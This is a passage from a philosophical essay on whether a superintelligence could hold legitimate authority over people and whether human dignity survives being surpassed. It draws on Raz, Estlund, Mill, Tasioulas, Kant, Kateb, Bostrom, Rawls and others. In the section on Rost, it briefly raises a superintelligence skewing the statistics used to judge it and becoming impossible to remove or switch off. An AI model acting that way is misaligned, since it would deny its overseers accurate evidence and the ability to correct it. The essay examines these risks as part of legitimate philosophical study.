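3. Independence: in the matter at hand, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

If all three hold, the command replaces her own weighing of the reasons. For example, when the traffic lights fail and a policewoman directs the cars, drivers would defeat the purpose if they each weighed her signals against their own opinion about who should go first.

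A superintelligence could pass this test on many questions. People already have reasons to avoid poisonous food additives, leave enough fish for next year and build high enough flood barriers. If the machine judges such things better than they do, they will satisfy those reasons more often by following it, as the earlier calculation about deferring to an adviser showed. A well-disposed machine would also base its commands on people's own reasons, as the dependence condition requires. Under a human government, a pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to officials about drug safety, because she knows more than they do. There would be fewer such exceptions under a superintelligence, because it would know more than she does too.

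Estlund would object that some people will reasonably doubt the machine's judgement. Raz seems to have partly accepted this objection in 2006, when he wrote that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". But Kirby finds passages that suggest the opposite and argues that Raz has to choose between the two views. If authority requires people to reliably believe that it is legitimate, they still rely on their own judgement when they obey, but a government may lack authority over citizens with false beliefs about what is good. If authority doesn't require this belief, a superintelligence could have authority over people who had every reason to distrust it.

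Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that people could assess a superintelligence's record. A legislature can hold a central bank to account because its members, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. Rost adds that perhaps only the machine could tell whether those statistics measured what people cared about. A well-disposed machine would not cheat, but people would have to know that it was well disposed.

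Rost's worry is too pessimistic about many everyday matters. I don't need medical knowledge to notice that fewer of my neighbours are dying, and we could compare towns that adopt a machine's traffic plan with similar towns that keep their own. The worry is much stronger for decisions that people make only once, such as whether to accept a peace treaty, because we can't observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

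*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for some weakness in the person who obeys, so it is justified only if a policy of obeying does not expose her to very similar problems. This is why checking matters. A man who cannot tell good investments from bad ones gains little by obeying an expert if he is just as bad at telling experts from swindlers.

### A drug dose and a spouse

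Suppose a woman needs warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves her at risk of a stroke and too much can make her bleed, and the right dose depends on her diet, her genes and her other medicines. She would have guessed 6 milligrams a day, but a machine instructs her to take 4. She already has reason to avoid strokes and bleeding, and choosing the dose herself would not enrich her life. She can also find out whether the machine is reliable because, as *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out, statistical studies and randomised trials can measure the accuracy of machine guidance in medicine. So the machine passes Raz's test, and she ought to take 4 milligrams.

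Knowing the right dose of warfarin does not entitle a machine to give it to a patient secretly. She may be foolish to refuse the dose, but Estlund is right that treating her requires her consent. Whether to take warfarin at all is also a different question from how much to take. If taking it meant giving up rugby, she might prefer a somewhat higher risk of stroke, and that choice depends on the kind of life she wants.

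Now suppose the machine offers to choose her husband. Twenty years later, 60 in 100 women like her who chose for themselves are happily married, compared with 90 in 100 who married the man the machine picked. She has reason to want a happy marriage, so the machine seems to satisfy the normal justification condition. But it fails the independence condition, since choosing whom to marry is a large part of what Raz meant by being the author of one's own life. This objection would hold even if the machine's success rate rose to 99 in 100, because it is about who makes the choice. Her husband might also be hurt to learn that she had married him on instructions.

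The independence condition limits commands, not advice. The machine could still tell her that her fiancé has hidden two convictions for violence, or suggest someone she would never have met. Even a woman who asks her parents to find her a husband has made her own choice, provided she can turn down the man they choose. But the machine has no right to make the decision for her. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* makes a similar point about decisions in general, that justifying a decision does not establish that the right person made it.

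Most decisions are somewhere between these two. Raz does not list the decisions his condition covers, so it is unclear whether it includes choosing a child's school or moving to another city for work. The condition also requires people to weigh deciding for themselves against deciding well, so more decisions might pass to machines as the machines improve. A superintelligence might also be the best judge of which decisions should pass to it. If it had authority over that question too, the condition would protect very little.

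Kirby quotes Raz as once stating that "reason never justifies abandoning one's autonomy", where autonomy means the right and duty to act on one's own judgement, all things considered. Under this principle, a person could let a machine decide many things for her, but she would always have to judge for herself whether to keep obeying it. Kirby notes, however, that Raz never justified the principle and apparently never explicitly repeated it in his later accounts of authority.

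### Handing over government by vote

In collective self-government, the members of a group direct their common affairs by making decisions that they can revise. One could naturally extend the independence condition to groups. A nation might want to decide for itself which languages its schools teach or how it commemorates a war, even if a machine would decide better.

Raz's theory gives democracy less support than this suggests. Rondel (*Raz on Authority and Democracy*, 2012) argues that the theory cannot convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification condition does not capture when a democracy is legitimate. If governments have authority only because they help people act on their reasons, democracy may be just a second-best arrangement for a world without philosopher kings, and a superintelligence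 might fill that role.

Other critics say that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Even if the Danish government could write better tax laws for Portugal than the Portuguese parliament does, the Portuguese would have no duty to obey it. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might provide the bond, though on Kirby's reading he lets them make the difference only in marginal cases. A defender of Raz can reply that the Danes lack authority because nobody in Portugal would follow their laws, so the laws would help nobody. But that reason would not rule out the authority of a superintelligence that people already obeyed.

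Estlund doubts the comparison between a people and a person. He argues that even if a nation were a single agent that governed itself, its members would not be governing themselves, because each would still be subject to the others. Democracy is distinctive because it gives nobody legal power over anyone who lacks the same power over them. A superintelligence that made laws for people would destroy this symmetry if they could make none for it. But Estlund also points out that voters help to rule other people, so he thinks a person's claim to a vote is far weaker than their claim to run their private life. If he is right, a machine that replaced parliament would take less from people than one that chose their spouses.

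Suppose 80 per cent of the world's adults voted to let a superintelligence govern permanently. A democrat might feel bound to respect the vote as an exercise of collective self-government. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this man would use his liberty once to give up all later use of it. The argument applies whether the master is cruel or kind.

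Mill's man binds only himself, but the vote would also bind the 20 per cent who opposed it and everyone born afterwards, which makes it harder to defend. However, a slave also gives up his private life, which the voters might keep. The German constitution also binds later generations, by forbidding any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles. But that rule takes one option away from later majorities to protect their power over nearly everything else, whereas the vote would take away that power.

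Revocable delegation avoids Mill's objection, because people can take back the power they delegate. Rost considers a superintelligence that the constitution limits to a specific domain, that humans can suspend or dissolve, and that they must periodically reauthorise. His historical model is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more capable than his fellow citizens and would suffer for breaking the rules. Nobody could force a superintelligence to resign, though it might do so simply because it was good.

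The right to revoke would also be of little use, like the off switch in Minsky's example, if people could no longer manage without the machine. They could guard against this by making one region govern itself without the machine each year, though this would cause some hardship for the people who lived there.

### Taking part and good results

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas thinks much discussion of AI misunderstands what people want from decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises the view, which he attributes to Russell, that the right action is whatever best satisfies human preferences. He proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognises many separate values and gives weight to how people reach decisions and whether they take part in them.

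Tasioulas holds that friendship, achievement, justice and mercy have no common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but several careers may suit her without any being the best. In that case, a superintelligence could rule out bad choices but could not identify the single right one, because there wouldn't be one. This limits Plato's argument however capable machines become.

When no option is better than the others, one might ask why people should vote instead of tossing a coin. Estlund argues that democracy is not just about fairness, because a coin toss gives everyone an equal chance and yet we would not accept being governed by one. He thinks we reject the coin because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent, but intelligence is little help in choosing when no option is better. Tasioulas's answer for individuals is that they express and develop their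 characters by choosing among good options, and something similar may be true of nations.

On procedures, he compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient may care only that the diagnosis is accurate, but a robot judge would sacrifice reciprocity among citizens, even if it were less biased than a human one. It could not share in human solidarity or answer for its decision as a human judge can. American law makes a related distinction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, with warnings about its limitations, but did not let the program determine the sentence.

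Preserving this reciprocity might do a lot of harm. Suppose human judges give seriously excessive sentences to 50 of every 1,000 offenders, and a machine would do so to 5. Keeping the human judges then means that 45 more people spend too long in prison, and they may not think reciprocity is worth that. A court could probably prevent most of this harm by having the machine flag sentences that seem excessive and requiring the judge to reconsider them and give reasons.

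Tasioulas also argues that living well consists in successfully doing worthwhile things, so a government could not make people's lives go well by putting a happiness drug in the water. Similarly, he thinks that voting and debating are valuable partly because they affirm that citizens are free and equal. In 2022 he doubted that artificial general intelligence would appear in the foreseeable future, and he discussed it mainly as a thought experiment about where human dignity comes from. He wrote that people have not yet worked out how to fit the value of animals into their ethics, and that general machine intelligence would make this problem more acute, because reason is a prominent part of what places human dignity above that of other known beings. He did not suggest that such machines would be entitled to rule. His case for human judges and voters does not depend on their reasoning better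 than machines, so it would still hold if machines reasoned better than anyone.

A sceptic can reply that most people care more about good government than about taking part in it. Many citizens do not vote, and a single vote among fifty million almost never changes the result. Tasioulas himself cites a 2021 poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. He takes this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. The poll is weak evidence that people do not care about taking part, because some respondents may have felt that their politicians already ignored them. A vote also has value beyond its chance of changing the result. Women who could not vote had good reason to object, even though each of them would have gained very little influence.

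The sceptic's reply would be more serious if machine rule had much better results. But a superintelligence could discover a cure and publish it without governing anybody, so most of the benefits of its intelligence do not require it to rule. Ruling would add only the benefits that people would miss by ignoring its advice. These could still be large, especially where one group's refusal harms another, as when a country will not contain an epidemic.

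Donahue thinks that rule by the wise would be flawed even then, because it gives people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. A nation that ended slavery through its own campaigns and votes achieved something it would not have if a machine had ended slavery for it. But the slaves would surely have preferred the machine if it had freed them fifty years sooner. Donahue's objection is more persuasive when the people harmed by a slow or mistaken decision are the ones who make it.

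## Human dignity and whether it depends on being the most capable

People who let a superintelligence govern them might give up a right, or the chance of an achievement, without being worth any less. Premise 4 of the loss argument implies that they would be worth less, because it makes human dignity depend either on autonomy or on standing above other beings. Whether the premise is true depends on what "dignity" means. The word can mean a status that everyone has equally, a high rank, the special place of the human species, or a nobility of character that varies from person to person. A superior intelligence would threaten some of these much more than others.

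### Price, status and respect

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, such as a lost spade, but a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. The theologian Ted Peters quotes Kant's description of dignity as "intrinsic, unconditioned, incomparable worth" in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025).

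Kant thought that skill and diligence at work have a market price, whereas keeping promises on principle has a worth beyond any price. A superintelligence could make the price of human skill collapse. A translator who charges £400 to translate a contract might find that a machine does it better for 4 pence. That would be a disaster for her income, but her dignity never depended on what she could charge.

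Human rights law uses "dignity" in much the same sense. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. It adds that they have reason and conscience, but does not require them to have more of either than anything else.

In 1977 the American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits. A judge who thinks a burglar is cruel and lazy still has to give him a fair hearing, so she owes him recognition respect but not appraisal respect. A superintelligence might earn more esteem than anyone alive for its mathematics, and perhaps for its patience, but that would give nobody a reason to deny the burglar his hearing. Turing's intellectuals, who fear for their commanding position,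 stand to lose esteem, but showing that they would lose anything else takes a further argument.

Kant also gives the best support for the autonomy half of premise 4, since he held that autonomy is the basis of dignity. But he used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to act on moral principles that one's own reason recognises. A prisoner who refuses to betray a friend has this capacity, even though his jailers decide when he eats and sleeps. Premise 3 is about a different kind of autonomy, which people lose when someone else runs their lives or could do so at will. The loss argument therefore uses "autonomy" in two senses, and people could lose the kind in premise 3 while keeping everything that Kant thought gave them dignity.

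Violating dignity is also different from destroying it. Slavery violates a slave's dignity but can't destroy it, because if it did, he would have no dignity left for his master to violate. If Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, its rule might permanently violate their dignity. That would be a serious charge against the machine and its makers for the power they held over people, but it would not show that anyone had become worth less.

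### Dignity as rank

Dignity was once a rank that belonged to nobles and holders of high office. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies have kept the high rank but given it to everyone. The guillotine is a grim example. Before the Revolution, French nobles condemned to death were usually beheaded, while commoners were usually hanged. The new penal code of 1791 extended the privilege of beheading to everyone condemned to death.

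People could keep a high rank with superintelligent machines above them, provided they had some way to insist on their privileges. Nobles never had to be at the top to hold their rank. The English barons of 1215 ranked below King John, but because they had an army, they could make him promise not to imprison free men without a lawful judgment. Rank still seems easier to lose than status, because a duke needs commoners in order to be a duke, and people might become the commoners if machines stood above them. If nobody could check the machines, people might have no way to insist on their privileges.

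Waldron also points out that courts dignify a defendant by listening to her own account of what she did. A superintelligent judge might predict every word of her defence and decide to skip the hearing. Its verdict would be just as accurate, but it would have treated her as an object to analyse. A well-disposed machine could listen anyway, so here too her dignity depends more on how the machine behaves than on how much it knows.

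### Kateb's highest species

George Kateb, an American political theorist, ties dignity much more closely to human superiority. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Dignity*, a review of his 2011 book of the same name, explains that he gives individuals a "status" and the species a "stature", and bases both on capacities that only humans have. The most important of these is language. According to The Montreal Review's *Human Dignity*, language lets people create a second world alongside the natural one, and makes them free, creative and continuously unpredictable. Kateb therefore considers humanity the only species partly outside nature, and concludes that "humanity is the highest species".

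A superintelligence threatens this account of dignity more than any other. It could use language at least as well as people do, create things nobody had imagined, and surprise everyone. If humanity's stature depends on humans being the only beings who can do these things, building a superintelligence would end that stature.

Kateb's defenders might reply that he is comparing humanity only with other species. *In Search of Human Dignity* (Eberle, 2012) describes the claim as one of a worth that "no other natural species" surpasses. A machine is not a natural species, so the claim would stay true. Chess players similarly call the best human player the world champion, although ordinary computers can beat him, and the title is still well worth winning. But this defence is awkward for Kateb, because he admires humanity for having partly escaped from nature, and humanity would now keep its place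 only if it were compared with the rest of nature. He could also say that a superintelligence is part of the second world that humans have made, and so adds to their stature, as a brilliant pupil adds to her teacher's. That seems a fair point, though humans would still no longer be the most capable.

If astronomers discovered that a far more inventive species had been living near another star for a million years, humans would learn that they had never been the highest species. They would lose a flattering belief about their rank, but Bach's music would be as good as before, and people would have as much reason to keep a promise to a neighbour. If learning that they had always been second would take so little from people, it is hard to see why becoming second should take away their dignity.

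Kateb's account also has an internal problem. Commonweal objects that some severely disabled people never develop the distinctive capacities on which Kateb bases dignity as far as some higher primates do. It also asks whether people who excel in self-reflective thought would have more dignity than others. If so, a superintelligence that excelled in it would presumably have more than anyone.

He is more persuasive about contented people. According to *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity* in the Jewish Review of Books, he treats dignity as an "existential" value, separate from morality, which deals with harm and suffering. He imagines a "brave new world" of happy, unharmed people whose drugs keep them satisfied with narrow lives. Such a world would not be immoral in his sense, but it would offend against human dignity. The example is relevant even if a superior intelligence is created successfully,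 because nobody need suffer then either. But the fault in his imagined world is how little people do and want, and a superior machine might encourage such lives or might help people out of them.

### Excellence, and Fukuyama's fear

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) draws a different lesson from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. It replies to opponents of human enhancement such as Leon Kass, who predicted that once man had mastered his own nature by technical means he would become "a contented cow". Bostrom agrees that Huxley's characters have little dignity, but he calls them subhuman rather than posthuman because their rulers have deliberately stunted their intellects and feelings. He defines a posthuman as someone whose abilities greatly exceed those of any present human.

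Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, which includes an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness. People have very different amounts of excellence, and he thinks posthumans might have more of it than any of us. A machine might too, but that would not lower what a person had achieved. Suppose a woman tells the truth at a public inquiry, knowing that it will end her career. Her behaviour is no less admirable because a machine always tells the truth, and one might well admire her more than the machine, since it had no career to lose. Whether people could still take pride in their accomplishments is a separate question.

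Bostrom's later essay *Dignity and Enhancement* suggests that dignity as a quality might become more important in a posthuman world, and that enhancement could help people notice forms of it that they now overlook. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes him for leaving out the doubts of Aurel Kolnai, the philosopher whose account of dignity as a quality he draws on. Kolnai wondered whether some moral order suited to human beings lies behind our sense of dignity. The criticism has some force here because, without any idea of what is admirable in a human being in particular, people might come to measure dignity by what machines do best, such as always staying calm and remembering every name.

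Bostrom's other opponent, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, thought that liberal democracy depends on the belief that every human being has an essential quality that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He called this quality Factor X. Bostrom takes him to fear that if other beings gained this status, infants, disabled people or unenhanced people in general might lose it. Bostrom replies that recognizing the moral status of some does not require denying it to others. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

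Bostrom is right that white men with property kept their rights when they lost their superior rank. But these newcomers all had much the same range of abilities as the people who admitted them, so they are a weaker precedent for a newcomer with vastly more ability than anyone else. He needs a reason to think the size of the difference does not matter.

### Enough is enough

The usual reason is that status depends on a threshold property, which gives full standing to everyone who has enough of it and nothing extra to those who have more. John Rawls called this a range property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls thought human equality works the same way. Anyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good is entitled to equal justice, and a saint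 or a genius is entitled to no more than that.

Suppose full standing requires a score of at least 50 for the relevant capacity, and Anna scores 120 and Ben 100. If a superior intelligence then arrived with a score of 1,000,000, Anna would no longer rank highest, but she and Ben would both still have full standing.

| What dignity depends on | Ben before the machine | Ben after it |
|---|---|---|
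| Having at least the minimum | Full standing | Full standing |
| How much capacity one has | 100 | 100 |
| One's capacity as a fraction of the highest anyone has | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

Ben loses dignity only if dignity depends on how his capacity compares with that of the most capable being. If it depends only on how much capacity he has, he has as much dignity as before, even though the machine has more. So the half of premise 4 about standing above others needs the comparative measure in the last row. That measure has absurd results even without machines. If Ben's cleverer neighbour Anna died, his fraction would rise from 0.83 to 1, and her death would therefore increase his dignity.

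Many philosophers object that any threshold is arbitrary, since there seems to be no important difference between a score of 49 and a score of 50. Few people mind when the law draws such a line for convenience, as when it lets someone drive on her seventeenth birthday but not the day before, but it would be disturbing if a person's basic worth were decided that way. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has pressed a deeper complaint, that if the capacity for moral agency matters so much, it is odd that having more of it than the threshold requires should count for nothing.

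The political philosopher Ian Carter proposed an answer in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argued that respecting people includes treating anyone with the minimum capacity for moral agency as opaque, which means not grading her powers of reasoning before deciding what she is owed. On this view, people should ignore differences above that minimum because taking them into account would itself be disrespectful. For example, an official who tested citizens' intelligence before deciding how politely to listen to them would insult even those who scored well.

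A superintelligence would almost certainly know how well each of us reasons. A teacher who has marked her pupils' exams knows this about them too, but she can still let all of them speak in class, and a well-disposed machine could show the same restraint. Such restraint doesn't suit every relationship, though. A doctor has to examine her patients, and a machine that had become everyone's guardian would have reasons to keep assessing us. The problem in that case would be the machine's role more than its ability.

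Wikler's argument about competence does not apply to this threshold, because people will still have a sense of justice and some idea of what they want, however complicated more capable agents make everyday life. It is a separate question whether there could be another threshold, far above the human one, that gives those who pass it a higher status.

If dignity requires only a minimum level of ability, people who meet that minimum keep their dignity even when something more capable exists, but the requirement can exclude people with the least ability. Rawls tried to include infants by counting the potential for moral personality as enough, but some people are born without that potential. Including them requires a different basis for dignity.

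### Dignity as a gift

In the Christian account, God gives people dignity by creating them in his image, and they can't earn or forfeit it. Catholic teaching extends this dignity to people who never reason at all. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments on artificial and human intelligence, mentions the fear that superintelligence, even if only hypothetical, could one day "eclipse the human person". It replies largely that a machine's intelligence consists in performing tasks, while human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. It also calls AI's computational abilities a fraction of what the human mind can do, and says that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment or the ability to form authentic relationships.

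That reply depends on what machines can't do, which may change, as the word "currently" implies. The idea that dignity is a gift is much more robust. If God gives each person dignity, then giving great intelligence to some other being doesn't take that dignity away. Christians have believed in superior intellects for two thousand years. Thomas Aquinas thought that angels understand immediately what people have to work out step by step, and he did not conclude that human beings lacked dignity.

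The Vatican also regards intelligence as an essential part of how people resemble God, so a more intelligent machine might seem to resemble him more closely. The note can answer that the capacity to understand belongs to human nature whether a person uses it "well or poorly", so people don't resemble God more or less depending on how well they use it. Some theologians would accept machines as sharing this likeness. Marius Dorobantu, an Orthodox theologian whom Peters quotes, sees nothing in Christian theology that rules out an AI one day becoming a person and sharing in the image of God.

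Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that, when he presented it, he said Christianity's most original contribution to the debate is the conviction that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". He based this conviction on their calling to a full life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others. This view does not require people to be better than machines at anything.

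Non-believers can accept that nobody has to earn dignity, even though they don't believe God gives it. Peters describes people conferring dignity on each person by treating her as an end in herself, after which she can claim it for herself. But people who confer dignity could presumably stop, a weakness the religious account avoids. It may be better to say that they recognise a worth she already has, though it is then harder to explain where that worth comes from.

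Peters ties dignity to selfhood, by which he means a centre of consciousness that has its own point of view and sets its own goals. Problem-solving is only one of his seven marks of intelligence, which also include interiority, self-reflection and judgement. A machine that merely calculated faster would have no claim to dignity. If a machine did become a self, people might owe it dignity, and they might become slave-owners if they kept it as a tool. He argues that the machine would not dehumanise us in either case, although it might shake our confidence about what makes us human.

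### The fourth blow

In 1917, Sigmund Freud described three blows to humanity's self-regard. Copernicus had removed humanity from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had given it the same ancestors as the apes. Freud added his own discovery that the ego "is not master in its own house", because unconscious wishes guide much of what people think and do. A 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint discusses a treatise by the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski, *Die vierte Kränkung*, whose title means roughly "the fourth blow" or "humiliation". Safranski's fourth blow is that machines will outdo people in many or all intellectual tasks, so intelligence can no longer be what makes humans special. This blow is especially humiliating because people built the machines.

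Safranski consoles his readers by saying that *Geist*, or spirit, has always made humans special, not intelligence. Spirit includes consciousness and an inner life of suffering, hope and fear. He calls people living spirit and AI dead spirit. He fears that people will mistake a good imitation for the real thing, like the man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* who falls in love with a mechanical woman and goes mad when he finds out what she is.

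The columnist objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, though scientists have barely begun to understand consciousness. The objection seems right. Also, if people base their dignity on whatever machines still lack, they will have to find a new basis whenever machines acquire it. An inner life may be a good reason to respect someone, but that reason is equally good whether or not anything else has one.

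The first three blows to human pride are mildly reassuring, because they did not make people less entitled to respect. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded long after Copernicus argued that the earth moves. Darwin's case is less reassuring, because eugenicists used his theory to argue that some people were worth less than others. They were wrong, but the harm they did shows that a blow to pride can be dangerous even if it leaves everyone's dignity intact.

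The fourth blow also differs from the others because a superintelligence would be new and might have a great deal of power. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud described things that had always been true, and their discoveries gave nothing new power over people, so people could get used to the news and carry on as before. Getting over the humiliation of being surpassed by a superintelligence would not reduce whatever power it had.

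### People as inferior machines

Joseph Weizenbaum's worry did not depend on machines becoming superior. At MIT he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed when some people took it seriously. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) drew a hostile review from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denies having set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. His main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether from computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it.

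Weizenbaum feared what would happen if people saw themselves only as the computer metaphor presents them. For example, he thought that many surgeons, after years of treating patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. A surgeon has to keep some distance while operating, but nobody should ever encourage the patient to see himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum believed that psychotherapy by computer would necessarily do so.

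According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy agreed that computers should not do things that nobody ought to do, but could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but also does harm. McCarthy has the stronger argument insofar as Weizenbaum was predicting how patients would react. Researchers could ask patients whether they come to think of themselves as objects, and some patients may feel less like a specimen with a machine than with a bored psychiatrist. McCarthy also distrusted the appeals in Weizenbaum's book to what people really are, because he thought applying them would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that people do not need experts to tell them what is right.

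The philosopher Vallor makes a similar criticism of the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be superhuman merely because it solved problems faster. He replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" On his website, he defined superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor objects that this reduces being human to completing tasks. In her view, OpenAI's charter goes further by defining artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work, which excludes playing with one's child. She thinks employers have encouraged people to see themselves as slow, replaceable machines since the Industrial Revolution, and that talk of superhuman AI has given them a new excuse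 to do so.

Bengio's question does not really answer Vallor's. She rejects computational theories of the brain but accepts that they might conceivably be true. Even if the brain is a machine, it does not follow that a person is worth only what she produces. But someone can call a system superhuman at chess or translation without implying that there is nothing more to life than such skills.

Vallor says that a truly superhuman being would be more like Superman, who loves, grieves and doubts more deeply than we do. But Superman surpasses the people of Metropolis in every respect that Vallor values, and nobody thinks they lose their dignity by living alongside him, so being surpassed is not what degrades people. The harm she describes comes from people judging one another by their output, which they could do without a superintelligence. Such judgments could still seriously affect how people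 treat one another. If a company calls its staff a slower kind of software, they keep their status as persons, but they may find it harder to get others to respect that status.

### Macklin's objection

Some sceptics would drop the word "dignity". *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), an editorial by the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin in the *British Medical Journal*, argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. When doctors worried about the dignity of dead bodies that medical students practise on, Macklin replied that the wishes of living relatives were what mattered.

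If she is right, losing dignity would just mean losing autonomy, so the loss argument would have one conclusion instead of two. Butler's complaint about rank would not be about dignity, because a person can still run her own life when something cleverer exists.

Dignity sometimes seems to require something that autonomy does not. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, ruling that the practice violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown, protested that the ban took away his job. Macklin's supporters may take the case to show only that dignity is a pretext for overruling people. According to Jewish Review of Books, many critics see talk of dignity as a way to restrict sexual, reproductive and end-of-life choices that people should be free to make. A superintelligence that protected people's dignity against their will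 could be exceptionally thorough in restricting such choices.

But suppose nurses make fun of a patient who was born unable to form any wishes about her life. She has no autonomy for them to interfere with and no relatives to offend, yet they still seem to wrong her. Macklin could say that the nurses fail to respect the patient as a person, since Macklin's formula mentions respect for persons as well as for their autonomy. That is a reasonable answer, but it keeps most of what people meant by dignity under a different name.

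Even a well-meaning superintelligence could insult the dignity of the people it served without reducing their autonomy. It might give them honest advice and leave every decision to them, but talk to them all as if they were young children.

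## Whether more capable beings could have a higher moral status

A firefighter who can carry either a woman or a cat out of a burning house should carry the woman. The cat's pain matters for its own sake, so the cat has moral status, but most people think the woman has more. Human beings might one day be in the cat's position. They could keep everything that dignity requires and still have to wait while a rescuer saved a superior being first.

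### From mice to persons and beyond

The usual reason for putting the woman first is that she can reflect, make plans and take responsibility for what she does, while a cat or a mouse cannot. If these capacities give people a higher moral status than mice, a being with far greater capacities might have a higher status than people. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Like most philosophers in this debate, he is writing about genetically enhanced humans, but the argument would apply equally to a machine with a mind.

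Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues by induction for levels of moral status above that of persons. He counts three known levels: rocks, which have none, then sentient animals such as sheep, then persons. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, seems able to improve without limit beyond the human level. Since the small range up to that level contains three levels of status, he thinks it unlikely that there are no more above it. He considers this argument stronger than the reasoning behind the search for intelligent aliens, because his starts from three cases and the search has only one inhabited planet to reason from.

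Three cases are still very few, and a series of steps can have a highest one. Tourists, permanent residents and citizens have increasingly secure rights to stay in a country, but it does not follow that some fourth group has a more secure right than citizens. The steps in Agar's series also add new kinds of capacity: sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons can act on reasons in a way that sheep cannot. If this pattern supports a higher status for any being, that being would need a further kind of capacity, so a machine that merely reasoned faster would not qualify.

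The argument also assumes that persons outrank mice because of their capacities, and much of McMahan's paper is about the problems with this assumption. Some people are born with cognitive capacities and potential no higher than a chimpanzee's, yet hardly anyone would allow a surgeon to kill one of them for organs. Anyone who gives these people the same status as everyone else accepts that beings with vastly different capacities can have equal status. Someone who holds this view can say the same of people and a superior machine, but then needs another reason for ranking people above chimpanzees. The obvious reason is that people belong to the human species. McMahan doubts that species matters, partly because many people think it is acceptable for scientists to use human embryos, which also belong to the species. He adds that if species did matter, supra-persons might belong to a different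 species with a higher status than ours.

### Buchanan's threshold

The main reply to the inductive argument comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that personhood is a threshold property, like the minimum that Rawls required for equal justice. On his view, a being crosses the threshold if it is accountable for reasons, which means roughly that it can give reasons, respond to them and answer for what it does. Others then ought to reason with it instead of manipulating it, but it would not gain a higher status by reasoning far better than they do. Buchanan points out that human beings differ in these abilities, yet we are not tempted to rank people by moral status.

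Agar answers that human equality is compatible with two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in a capacity makes any difference to status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they divide students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two students in the intermediate class may know very different amounts, but either would move up if she learned enough. Everyone we have met falls within the human range, so we cannot infer from human equality which kind of threshold personhood is.

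Agar is right about that, but the school has an advanced class because students who can already read novels need different lessons. To justify a moral status above that of persons, someone would have to say what beings with that status could do that called for different treatment. Without such an account, Buchanan finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing, though he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

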